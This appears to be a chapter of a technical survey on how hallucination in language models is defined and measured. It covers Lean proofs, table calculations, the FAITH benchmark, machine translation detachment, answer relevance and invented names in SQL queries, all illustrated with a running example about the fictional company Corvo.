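*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks over judgements of plausibility wherever possible. The strictest is to write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, but the statement proved may not be the one somebody wanted to prove.

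Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A straightforward Lean version might use the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, making the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will reject any proof of it.

A mistranslation that makes the statement easier to prove is worse, because the proof then succeeds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about functions reaching a maximum, which becomes trivial if the translator reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". The same reversal can happen with Corvo. "There is a plant with at least as many staff as every plant" identifies a largest plant, but the reversed version, "For every plant there is a plant with at least as many staff",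 is true of any table, since each plant matches itself.

A paper's formal proof sometimes proves something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an AI model, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 results, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper gives Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, as its main result, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper.

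A formal proof may also take a different route from the written argument. *FormalScience* (2026) found this in physics problems, and also found a case where the Lean code represented a quantum state vector as a single complex number. A proof by another route shows that the conclusion is right, but not that the written argument is. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore counts a Lean result as strong evidence about a written step only if the result tests that same step and the formal statement matches the written one.

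Whether the two statements match does not depend on whether they are true, as *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) makes explicit. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translation into Lean on 227 textbook statements, 18 of which are false as printed or lost their context during extraction. An accurate translation of a false statement is also false. Lean can prove that 240 + 110 = 350, but not that Porto employs 110 people or that Corvo has no head office.

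### Derived cells, totals and comparisons

In a table, reasoning produces derived values, which the model calculates instead of copying. A derived value can be wrong because the model used the wrong inputs, chose the wrong operation or miscalculated the result. These three categories extend the text definition and do not come from a published benchmark.

| Derived value | Sound | Wrong input | Wrong operation | Wrong result |
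|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 240 + 110 = 350 | 240 + 130 = 370 | 240 − 110 = 130 | 240 + 110 = 360 |
| Porto's share of staff | 110 / 350 = 31% | 130 / 370 = 35% | 110 / 240 = 46% | 110 / 350 = 41% |
| Is Porto at least half the size of Lisbon? | 110 / 240 = 46%, no | 130 / 240 = 54%, yes | 110 / 350 = 31%, no | 110 / 240 = 51%, yes |

Errors in reasoning are hardest to spot in comparisons, because a yes-or-no answer is often right by accident. In the last row, dividing by the company's total staff instead of Lisbon's still gives the correct "no".

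A finished table usually contains only results. The false 130 for Porto might be a misreading, but 130 is also the difference between the two headcounts, so the model could have subtracted them and put the answer in the wrong cell. The sum rule in the previous section would reveal a conflict with the total but not how the error arose.

One remedy is to ask for the working. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Complex Table Parsers*, had GPT-3.5 return the headers and cells it had selected and the operation it had applied, along with its answer. The equivalent for Corvo would be:

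`{"total_staff": 350, "inputs": [240, 110], "operation": "sum"}`

The model could still write this record after arriving at 350 some other way. A safer approach is for the model to supply only the inputs and the operation and for software to calculate the result, as with a spreadsheet formula. This eliminates arithmetic errors, but the model can still supply the wrong inputs or operation. The same mistakes occur in database queries as logic errors.

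### FAITH and the missing figures

The largest test of derived values among these studies comes from company accounts. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, took sentences from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, hid one figure in each test item and asked models to restore it. The model sees the report's tables, the text that introduces them and the sentences before and after the gap. A fair item has to meet three conditions:

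- Uniqueness: only one answer fits. "The company's [blank] has improved" fails, because revenue and profit margin would both fit.
- Consistency: the hidden figure agrees with the tables. A sentence that says $500 thousand where the table has $500 million would penalise a correct model.
- Answerability: the model can work out the figure from what it sees.

Finance experts labelled 1,124 figures from nine companies and judged 300 of them answerable. The researchers then gave the same figures to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to test whether software could judge answerability. When all three models called a figure answerable, the experts agreed in 276 of 287 cases. The researchers therefore kept only unanimous cases for the main dataset, which has 2,406 items from 453 companies.

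The items fall into four types. A direct lookup copies one cell. A comparative calculation, such as growth since last year, uses one measure across periods or categories. A bivariate calculation, such as a profit margin, combines two measures. A multivariate calculation involves at least three measures or several operations. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the main dataset.

| Model | Overall | Lookup (1,606) | Comparative (635) | Bivariate (135) | Multivariate (10) |
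|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.2 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.9 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 70.0 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
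| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.2 | 45.8 | 59.4 | 70.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 45.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 40.8 | 45.3 | 33.2 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.8 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 30.6 | 27.1 | 35.7 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

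Claude's 82.6% for comparative calculations is almost certainly a misprint. It would lower Claude's overall accuracy to about 92%, and the published overall figure requires about 96%. The four types add up to 2,386 items, 20 fewer than the total. The researchers took each item's type from the models that answered it correctly, so the missing 20 are probably the ones no model answered correctly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as calculations become more complex. In their pilot, where human experts assigned the calculation types, all 16 models did worse on comparative calculations than on lookups, which supports the conclusion for that step. But on the main dataset, nine of the 16 did better on comparative calculations. The multivariate scores are based on ten items, so each item is worth ten percentage points.

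The top scores may be close to the highest possible. If unanimous judgements are wrong as often as in the pilot, about 90 of the 2,406 items have no answer in the text, and Claude missed only about 106. The three models that selected the items, all since superseded, also took the test and came first, second and third. Their selection may have helped them by excluding items they found confusing.

The scoring is also lenient about rounding. It compares two numbers at the precision of the less precise one, so an answer of 100 would match a true figure of 110.

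### Is a calculation error an intrinsic hallucination?

Zhang and colleagues call every error on FAITH an intrinsic hallucination. This label fits errors in simple sums. For example, a total of 360 contradicts the Corvo text when combined with the summing rule. Without that rule, the error would be extrinsic, because Corvo might also have a head office that the text doesn't mention.

Many FAITH errors involve units or scale rather than miscalculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 8.1% of items but had the wrong value in only 2.2%, so most of its failures were problems with units. Llama 3.3 70B often found the right number but left out its scale, writing "$150" for $150 million. Correcting these scale errors would raise its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

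One item shows that a wrong answer can be far from a plain contradiction. A fund had bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, and the hidden figure was the $20.2 million the fund paid for its share. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of $62.1 million. Their arithmetic was right but left out the mortgage. Gemini 2.5 Pro found in a table that an 18.1% share of the property carried $7.2 million of debt. From this it calculated a total debt of $39.7 million, subtracted that from the purchase price and took 90% of the remainder, which gave $20.2 million.

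Gemini's method was sound, but it calculated 7.2 / 0.181 as 39.7 instead of 39.78. Exact arithmetic gives $20.1 million, which FAITH would mark wrong, so Gemini, the only model to pass this item, passed because of its arithmetic error. Zhang and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for grading only final answers, but they also grade only final answers in FAITH, although they ask each model to write out its reasoning.

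"Intrinsic hallucination" is a fair label for a wrong figure when the source determines the right one. The label doesn't identify the cause of the error, and a developer would need to know whether the model misread a cell, ignored the mortgage or dropped the word "million".

### Attention and internal representations

Models can fail even when the answer is in their input. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside small models in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They put 5,000 questions about films to Llama 2 7B, each with up to 20 triples from a knowledge graph, written out as text and including the answer. They took two measurements as the model replied.

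The first measure, Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR), uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when producing the next one. SSR is the average attention on the triples that directly link the question to the answer, minus the attention on everything else. The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) compares the model's internal representation of each answer word with its representations of the relevant triples and takes the closest match. Both range from −1 to 1. The researchers split the answers at the median of each measure and calculated how many were wrong in each group. They repeated this for questions that need two links in the graph and for 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables.

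| Attention on the direct link | Alignment with the triples | One link | Two links | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| low | high | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| low | low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| high | low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Answers with broad attention and high alignment were wrong least often in all three tests, but the results for the other groups varied between tests. Poorly aligned answers with concentrated attention were wrong less often than those with broad attention on one-link questions, but far more often on two-link questions. SSR and SAS each correlated weakly with correctness on the one-link questions (−0.05 and 0.15). On tables, the model failed more than 80% of the time in every group, so that test provides little evidence about what separates good answers from bad ones.

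Li, Han and colleagues attribute poor alignment to the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that store much of its factual knowledge. They argue that the model relies on this stored knowledge when it should use the triples. But they measured the output of a whole layer, which also reflects attention. They also observed the model without intervening in it, as they acknowledge, so the results don't establish that either pattern causes errors.

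A detector trained on the two measurements distinguished wrong answers from right ones much better than six existing methods, with an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 2 7B against 0.69 for the next best. But it missed 48% of the wrong answers, and 44% of the answers it flagged were correct. It is also hard to apply in practice, because the researchers used the correct answer to find the triples that link the question to it, and that answer is unavailable when a model fills in a new table.

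## Content that is irrelevant to the request

A hallucination can also be defined as content that is irrelevant to the request or to the supplied material, even if it is true. Suppose a user asks how many people work at Corvo's Porto plant, and the model replies that the Lisbon plant opened in 2019. This reply is a hallucination under this definition because it doesn't answer the question. None of the earlier definitions covers it, since it is true, the source supports it and it doesn't contradict itself. The idea comes from machine translation, where the early examples were much stranger than this one.

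### Translations detached from their source

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material". They provoked such output by altering the input slightly. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a simplified version of the test:

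1. The system translates a German sentence into English.
2. If the result overlaps enough with a human translation (an adjusted BLEU above 0.09), software puts a common word in front of the German sentence, and the system translates it again.
3. If the second translation shares almost no wording with the first (below 0.01), it counts as a hallucination.

Of the 100 training sentences the system had memorised most strongly, 51 failed this test, compared with one of 100 others. When the researchers measured memorisation by exact matches only, the figures were eight and four.

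Systems also produce detached translations from unaltered input. In one of Raunak and colleagues' examples, a system translated a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark about the privilege of fighting. Bad training data can cause this. The researchers added 21,000 mismatched pairs to a training set of 160,000, giving many different German sentences the same few English "translations". The resulting system translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation as one about a football player's victory.

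Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, found that many fluent hallucinations keep some link to the source. They call these strongly detached, as when a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm". They call a translation fully detached when it has no such link, as when an invitation to open the windows and enjoy the view became praise for friendly staff. Professional translators annotated 3,415 translations and found 118 that were fully detached, 90 that were strongly detached, 86 that repeated phrases senselessly and another 1,073 with ordinary errors. The researchers had selected translations that looked suspicious, so these numbers don't show how common hallucinations are.

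Guerreiro and colleagues don't count a mistranslated name or date as a hallucination, because it is still an attempt to translate the source. By this reasoning, a translation of the Corvo text that gave Porto 130 staff would contain an error but not a hallucination. Under the definition based on faithfulness, the same error would be an intrinsic hallucination. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a later paper on translation from Sinhala, doesn't follow Guerreiro and colleagues' rule. It uses their scale of detachment but classifies swapped names and altered numbers as "strongly detached".

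### Wider definitions

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* gives the standard definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The sentence about blood and history is grammatical but nonsensical as a translation. The survey also describes extrinsic hallucinations in data-to-text work as extra information "irrelevant to the input". Its example is a basketball report that mentions Houston's recent winning streak, which is not in the input table. A fan would find the streak relevant, so "irrelevant" here means "unsupported by the input".

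Zhang and colleagues, in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, divide a user's input into the instruction and the material to work on. They use "input-conflicting hallucination" for output that conflicts with either one, and they attribute conflict with the instruction to a misunderstanding of what the user wants. But they don't count every unhelpful answer as a hallucination. If a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "The capital of a European country", they call the reply ambiguous.

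*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines translation hallucination more broadly, as any output that departs from the explicit or implicit constraints of the instruction or the source. In one example, the user asked for a line about small arms to be translated into Japanese, and the model translated the content correctly but into Chinese.

Such a broad definition makes hallucination counts hard to compare. Wu and colleagues collected 5,435 faulty translations from about 16 million. Of GPT-4o-mini's faulty translations, 69.2% were in the wrong language, while 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's contained invented additions. Both kinds of error count as hallucinations, but a developer would need different remedies for the two models. The researchers also tested 17 models on the same source sentences and found hallucination rates from 33% to 84%. These rates are high partly because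 every sentence had already caused at least one model to fail. On older benchmarks, leading models' hallucination rates were close to zero.

### Three kinds of irrelevance

"Irrelevant" covers at least three cases. Here the user has supplied the Corvo text and asked how many people work at the Porto plant.

| Case | Reply | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated output | "The staff were very friendly" | no |
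| True but surplus detail | "110. The plant opened in 2021" | yes |
| Answer to a different question | "The Lisbon plant employs 240 people" | yes |

Extra detail is the hardest of these to judge, because some additions help. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) studies what language models add in commercial translation. Some additions are appropriate, such as writing out an acronym in full. Others are chatter, such as "Certainly!" before the translation. When asked to put "1/3" into Japanese, one model explained that a fraction needs no translation and then offered a Japanese version anyway. The riskiest additions are short and plausible. In one case, an English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named the country as North Korea. Even if the writer meant North Korea, they may have had political reasons for not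 naming it.

The entailment tests used for faithfulness don't measure relevance. They put an off-topic sentence, such as van Deemter's example "The cat is on the mat", in the same class as an unsupported sentence about the right subject. They also accept irrelevant statements that the source supports. For example, the Corvo text entails the statement about Lisbon's 240 staff, which doesn't answer a question about Porto. A checker therefore has to compare the output with the request as well as with the source.

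### Measuring relevance in text

One approach is to measure how much the output depends on the input. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) tests several hypotheses about detached translations, including that the system relies too much on the words it has already written and that it relies on only a few words of the source throughout. Unusual attention alone was a poor signal of hallucination in Guerreiro and colleagues' study, where almost all the translations with attention concentrated on the marker at the end of the source sentence were correct. The system's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of its words, worked best among the methods that need no human translation.

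Vasileva and Sim had no access to the translating model's attention, so they used software that matches words in the translation with words in the source. It flags any run of two or three words without a match. A threshold of three would miss the two-word "Van Noord-Korea", while a lower threshold produces more false alarms. Another option is to score how similar the source and translation are in meaning. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) does this on a scale from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (fully equivalent). But Vasileva and Sim found a similarity score inadequate for detecting short additions that stay on topic.

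For question answering, *Ragas* (2023) works backwards from the answer. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. Software converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the user's question q:

`answer relevance = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)`

Here qᵢ is a generated question and sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the answer is "The Porto plant employs 110 people and opened in 2021", some generated questions will probably be about the opening year, which lowers the score. By design, the measure does not test whether the answer is true, so an answer that gave 130 employees would score as well as one that gave 110. It may also give a high score to an answer about the wrong plant, because "How many people work at the Lisbon plant?" differs from the user's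 question by only one word and the two embeddings are probably close.

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found that some generated questions were trivial paraphrases or wrong, and that the cosine scores were hard to interpret. The score is more useful alongside a faithfulness score, as *ragR* (2026) recommends, because together they help distinguish unsupported answers from answers that don't address the question.

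Human labels avoid the problems of cosine scores but are expensive. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had people mark full and partial hallucinations, defined as information completely unrelated to the input, in 18 translation directions. They found that most conclusions about detectors drawn from a single language pair did not hold across the larger set.

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes irrelevance as one of five labels for 1,103 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The label applies when something unrelated to the conversation's topic comes up. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels overall, but models were very bad at recognising irrelevance. GPT-4 had an F1 of 5.7 out of 100 for irrelevance, compared with 55.7 for reasoning errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on irrelevance, with 11.5 after seeing an example. Newer models are probably much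 better at following a conversation.

*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a newer method on 210 of the same conversations, which are about tasks such as finding a bus. The method builds databases from the text of the conversations and queries them to check the replies. It should be better at catching a wrong departure time than an irrelevant remark, because a database of bus times doesn't record what the user wanted to know.

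### Surplus rows and columns

The extension to tables is derived here from the text definition. Suppose the user wants the city and staff of each Corvo plant:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Surplus row | another company's plant in Madrid |
| Surplus column | the year each plant opened |
| Wrong level of detail | one row for the whole company, or one per shift |
| Wrong entity | a correct table of another company's plants |

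Two ratios measure these faults:

`row precision = relevant rows returned / all rows returned`

`column precision = requested columns returned / all columns returned`

A row is relevant if it describes one of the things requested at the requested level, even if some of its cells are false. Porto's row is therefore relevant, although its staff figure of 130 is false. In the faulty Plant table, two of the three rows concern Corvo, so row precision is 67%. The original request specified all six columns, so column precision is 100%.

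If the user had asked only for city and staff, "opened" and "manager" would be surplus. It seems fair to leave out the two key columns, which software may need to link the tables. Column precision is then 2/4, or 50%. Multiplying the two ratios gives the share of cells that the user asked for:

`2/3 × 2/4 = 1/3`

That is four of the twelve cells outside the key columns. Each ratio needs a matching recall measure, since a table containing only the Lisbon row would have perfect row precision.

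The Madrid row would be irrelevant even if every cell in it were true. Suppose the source also described a rival company with a Madrid plant that opened in 2015 and employs 90 people, and the model had entered the rival in Company as C9. The row would then be faithful, true and consistent with the foreign key rule, but row precision would still be 67%. If its company_id were C1 instead, the row would be on topic but false, because it would describe a Corvo plant that doesn't exist. A checker who sees only the table can't tell whether the model chose the wrong company or wrote the wrong key.

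A table for the wrong company has a row precision of zero, even if every value is correct and every requested column is present. A table at the wrong level of detail also scores zero, which can be too harsh. If the table has one row per shift, the user can add up the shifts to get Lisbon's 240 staff, but they can't recover the figures for each plant from a company total.

Row precision also describes the travel assistant's mistake with afternoon flights more clearly. At most 11 of the 45 real flights it listed, or 24%, were relevant.

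### The case for calling it an instruction-following error

Irrelevant content that is true gives nobody a false belief, so one can argue that it is a failure to follow instructions rather than a hallucination. The two problems may also need different remedies. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) describes a small Gemma model that chatted with the user or continued the source text instead of translating it, and calls these instruction-following failures. In the published examples, amplifying one internal feature associated with starting a translation corrected the failures without giving the model new facts.

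*OpenSearch-SQL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists irrelevant content as a form of hallucination. For models that write database queries, it also counts failure to follow the prompt's instructions.

For prose, the objection is convincing. Someone who asks about Porto and also learns when the plant opened can ignore the extra sentence. Software that reads a table may not ignore an extra row. Suppose the correct Plant table also contained the rival's Madrid plant, and a program added up the staff:

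`SELECT SUM(staff) FROM Plant`

The result would be 440 instead of 350, and a count of Corvo's plants would give three instead of two. An unneeded join in a query can inflate totals in the same way. A row labelled "Total", with the correct figure of 350, would cause a larger error, because adding it to the figures for the two plants gives 700. Even "Certainly!" before a JSON record can make a strict parser reject the whole output.

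But the software example doesn't justify calling all irrelevant content hallucination. If the Madrid row has the correct company_id, a program could exclude it by selecting only rows with C1, so the false total is partly due to the program. If the table has no company column, it falsely implies that Corvo has a plant in Madrid. The extra row is then a hallucination under the definition based on factuality, and no separate rule about relevance is needed. An extra column of correct opening years implies nothing false and doesn't change the staff total, so it is better called an "instruction-following error".

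## Queries, code and tool calls that name things that do not exist

Suppose a user asks how many people work at Corvo's Porto plant, and the model writes a query for the company's database instead of an answer:

`SELECT headcount FROM Plant WHERE city = 'Porto'`

The query makes no statement about Porto that could be false, but it works only if the Plant table has columns named "headcount" and "city". The table has no "headcount" column; the real one is named "staff". Every name in a query, program or tool call implies that the named thing exists. The narrowest definition of hallucination for such output covers only references to things that do not exist. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, applies the word to "code references which don't exist at all" and treats other mistakes as bugs.

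Table and column names in a query are unusually easy to check because the database keeps a catalogue of its tables and columns. A column missing from the catalogue doesn't exist, so the closed-world assumption is safe. But the catalogue doesn't show whether the city's name is stored as "Porto", or whether the "staff" column includes the contractors the user had in mind.

### Six kinds of faulty query

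Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, classified the errors models make when translating questions into SQL, the standard query language for databases. The first three types below are schema-based hallucinations, which misuse tables, columns or stored values. The last three are logic-based hallucinations, which combine these elements wrongly. The example queries are invented for Corvo, but the percentages are the paper's shares for each type. They add up to 160%, so one query can have several errors.

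| Type | Question | Faulty query | Result on the correct Corvo tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema contradiction (30%) | How many people does the Porto plant's owner employ? | `SELECT total_staff FROM Plant WHERE city = 'Porto'` | error, because total_staff is in Company |
| Attribute overanalysis (49%) | Which plant has the most staff? | `SELECT city, staff FROM Plant ORDER BY staff DESC LIMIT 1` | Lisbon, plus a surplus 240 |
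| Value misrepresentation (24%) | How many people work in Porto? | `SELECT staff FROM Plant WHERE city = 'OPO'` | no rows |
| Join redundancy (15%) | How many people work in Porto? | `SELECT p.staff FROM Plant p JOIN Company c ON p.company_id = c.company_id WHERE p.city = 'Porto'` | 110, which is correct |
| Clause abuse (25%) | How many people work at all the plants together? | `SELECT SUM(staff) FROM Plant GROUP BY city` | 240 and 110 instead of 350 |
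| Mathematical delusion (17%) | What is the average staff per plant? | `SELECT DIVIDE(SUM(staff), COUNT(*)) FROM Plant` | error, because there is no DIVIDE function |

Only two of the six queries produce an error message. Queries with the most common type of error, attribute overanalysis, refer only to real columns, so by the previous section's reasoning this type is an instruction-following error. Qu and colleagues call all six types intrinsic hallucinations because they consider each query to contradict the question, the schema or the rules of SQL. That classification is hard to defend for a query that contains a redundant join but returns the right figure.

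Their remedy has the model write a rough query first and take the table and column names from it, because models have seen a great deal of SQL in training but few exercises in listing the relevant columns. The model then plans the logic as a series of data-analysis steps before writing the final query. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about realistic databases, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 46.4% to 56.2%.

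### Faults that recur and faults that emerge

Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, used the same six types to study when a fault first appears. Their software breaks a correct query into steps of increasing complexity, each of which runs by itself. For Corvo, the steps might be:

1. `SELECT city FROM Plant`
2. `SELECT city FROM Plant WHERE opened > 2018`
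3. `SELECT city FROM Plant WHERE opened > 2018 ORDER BY staff DESC LIMIT 1`

GPT-4o-mini writes a question to match each step, and the model under test translates each question into SQL. A type of fault is recurrent if it occurs in an earlier step and again in the last one, and emergent if it occurs only in the last. The two steps need not contain the same mistake, so a model that invents a "town" column in step 1 and a "headcount" column in step 3 has a recurrent schema contradiction.

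The researchers expanded 500 BIRD questions into 1,384 steps and tested five models, all now old. Schema contradictions recurred relatively often. Clause abuse was more likely than other types to emerge at the end, perhaps because the final query has more clauses to get wrong. When the models could see their earlier questions and queries, recurrence generally rose and emergence generally fell. Average accuracy barely changed (38.3% without the history, 37.6% with it). Recurrence may have risen because the models copied their own earlier mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test this.

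Moore and colleagues assigned the labels using fixed rules and didn't validate the labels against human judgement. A query with more joins than the reference query counts as redundant even if it returns the same result, and the harmless shorthand `Plant.*` can count as a schema contradiction. The figures therefore partly measure how much a query differs from one particular correct answer.

Xie and colleagues designed OpenSearch-SQL around a similar concern. Their system divides the work among several model calls, so if the call that selects columns invents a name, that name can pass into the call that writes the query. Their definition of hallucination is much broader than Qu's and includes typing and syntax errors, differences between runs caused by random sampling, and errors caused by small changes to the prompt. Suppose a model writes the correct query for Porto's staff seven times out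 of ten and selects the "opened" column instead of "staff" the other three times. All ten queries name real columns, but Xie and colleagues would count the three wrong ones as hallucinations.

They include this variation "for convenience in handling", since generating several queries and taking a vote reduces it along with other faults. That is a sensible way to organise repairs, but nobody can apply it as a definition to a single query, because variation is a property of a set of outputs.

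### The Hallucination Index

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, give a formal condition that does apply to a single query. A query S is free of schema hallucination if and only if:

`for every pair (t, c) in refs(S): t is a table in the schema AND c is a column of t`

Here refs(S) is the set of table-and-column pairs that the query mentions. Their definition in words also rules out functions that the database doesn't support, but the formula doesn't check for them, so the DIVIDE query above would pass.

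The Hallucination Index measures how far a query falls short of the condition. It looks at references of the form alias.column, where an alias is a short name that the query gives to a table:

`Hidx = references to columns that do not exist / all distinct references`

Take this query:

`SELECT p.city, p.headcount FROM Plant p JOIN Company c ON p.company_id = c.company_id`

The query has four references: p.city, p.headcount, p.company_id and c.company_id. Only p.headcount is invented, so the index is 1/4, or 0.25. Its size matters little in practice, because a single invented column makes the database reject the whole query.

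A query can have an index of zero and still contain invented names. The query that opened this section gives its table no alias, so the software finds no references in it to check. The software also skips aliases defined in a nested query. Some repairs are risky too, because if a real column ends in an underscore followed by the invented name, the software substitutes the real one. In Corvo's Plant table, "p.id" could become either plant_id or company_id. The published rule doesn't determine which, and the wrong choice would run without an error.

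Mishra and colleagues tested their system with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions about an eight-table sales database. In the first condition, the model received only the question. In the second, it also received a manually written schema description. In the third, the software selected the relevant tables from the live catalogue and checked the resulting query.

| Condition | Failed to run | Ran but gave a wrong result | Correct |
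|---|---|---|---|
| No schema | 488 | 1 | 11 |
| Hand-written schema | 25 | 165 | 310 |
| Live catalogue and checks | 13 | 174 | 313 |

The researchers examined 50 of the 488 failures by hand. In 41, the model had invented a table or column, in seven it had put a real column in the wrong table, and in two it had used the syntax of another database product. A model that has never seen the schema can do little but guess at names, so the result mainly supports supplying the schema. Using the live catalogue saves the work of writing and updating a description, but any gain in accuracy over the hand-written version was within the margin of error.

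Supplying the schema nearly eliminated the visible failures, and most of the remaining errors were wrong results with no warning. When told that a query had run but returned the wrong result, the model corrected none of the 174 such queries. The researchers call these cases "reasoning hallucinations", although all the names in them are real.

### Running without an error

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) use "silent hallucination" for a query that runs but returns a wrong result. They trace many such queries to business rules that no schema contains. A semantic layer describes those rules, such as which table to use for "sales" and how to calculate a profit margin. They asked three models 100 questions about a retail database, first with the schema alone and then with the schema and a hand-written document of about 9,000 characters.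 They excluded one question because its reference query exceeded the memory limit.

| Model | Schema only | Schema and document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The document mattered more than the choice of model, since the differences between models in either condition were small enough to be due to chance. In one typical error, the inventory table held a daily count for each product, and the models added up the counts for all the days, which gave totals about a thousand times too high. The same could happen at Corvo if Plant held one row per plant per month. A query in which every name was real could then add up a year's rows and return a staff of 12 × 350 = 4,200 instead of 350.

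Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, and their test favours the document. They deliberately included questions that depend on the dataset's conventions, and an analyst who knew the dataset wrote those conventions into the document. They also didn't count silent errors separately from queries that failed. The result is still good evidence that a schema alone doesn't provide enough information, though almost a third of the answers were wrong even with the document.

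Some semantic layers build the query from fixed definitions and return an error for any undefined measure. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, a test by dbt Labs found that when such systems failed, they usually declined to answer, whereas models writing SQL directly confidently gave wrong numbers. Asking a language model to review finished queries is less dependable. On NL2SQL-Bugs, a set of 2,018 annotated examples, the best models were about 75% accurate at judging whether a query had a semantic error.

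Even a correct result doesn't prove that the query was right. Suppose the user asks which Corvo plant opened most recently, and the model writes:

`SELECT city FROM Plant ORDER BY staff LIMIT 1`

This query finds the smallest plant. It returns Porto, which is also the newest, so a benchmark that compares results would mark the query correct. The query would return the wrong plant once Corvo opened one larger than Porto.

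Conversely, a query with a redundant join answers the right question but depends on a table it does not need. On the correct tables, joining Plant to Company changes nothing, since every plant matches one company. On the faulty tables, the same join drops the Madrid row because its company reference, C9, matches no company, so a count of plants falls from three to two.

Qu and colleagues accept that a hallucination need not cause an error. They distinguish the two partly by timing, because a developer can observe a hallucination while the model is still choosing columns but usually detects an error only after running the query. This distinction helps in designing a system, but it is a weak basis for a definition because any logic error can also be visible early. It is clearer to call an invented name a hallucination and a wrong combination of real names a logic error. The value 'OPO' counts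 as an invented name because the city column does not contain it. But the database won't flag the mistake, since the query returns an empty result, which is also the correct response for a city where Corvo has no plant.

### Functions, signatures and compilers

Definitions of hallucination also differ in breadth for ordinary programs. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a manual study of generated code, counts conflicts with the user's requirements as hallucinations and finds them frequent. It lists poor readability and low efficiency among the consequences, so a slow program that gives the right answer could contain a hallucination. Willison's narrower definition excludes such programs.

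Willison considers invented functions the least harmful hallucinations because running the code exposes them at once, and the model can often fix them when given the error message. But running the code exposes only the calls that execute. In Python, a call to an invented function in a branch that handles plant closures may go unnoticed until a plant closes. A compiler for a statically typed language checks every line before the program runs.

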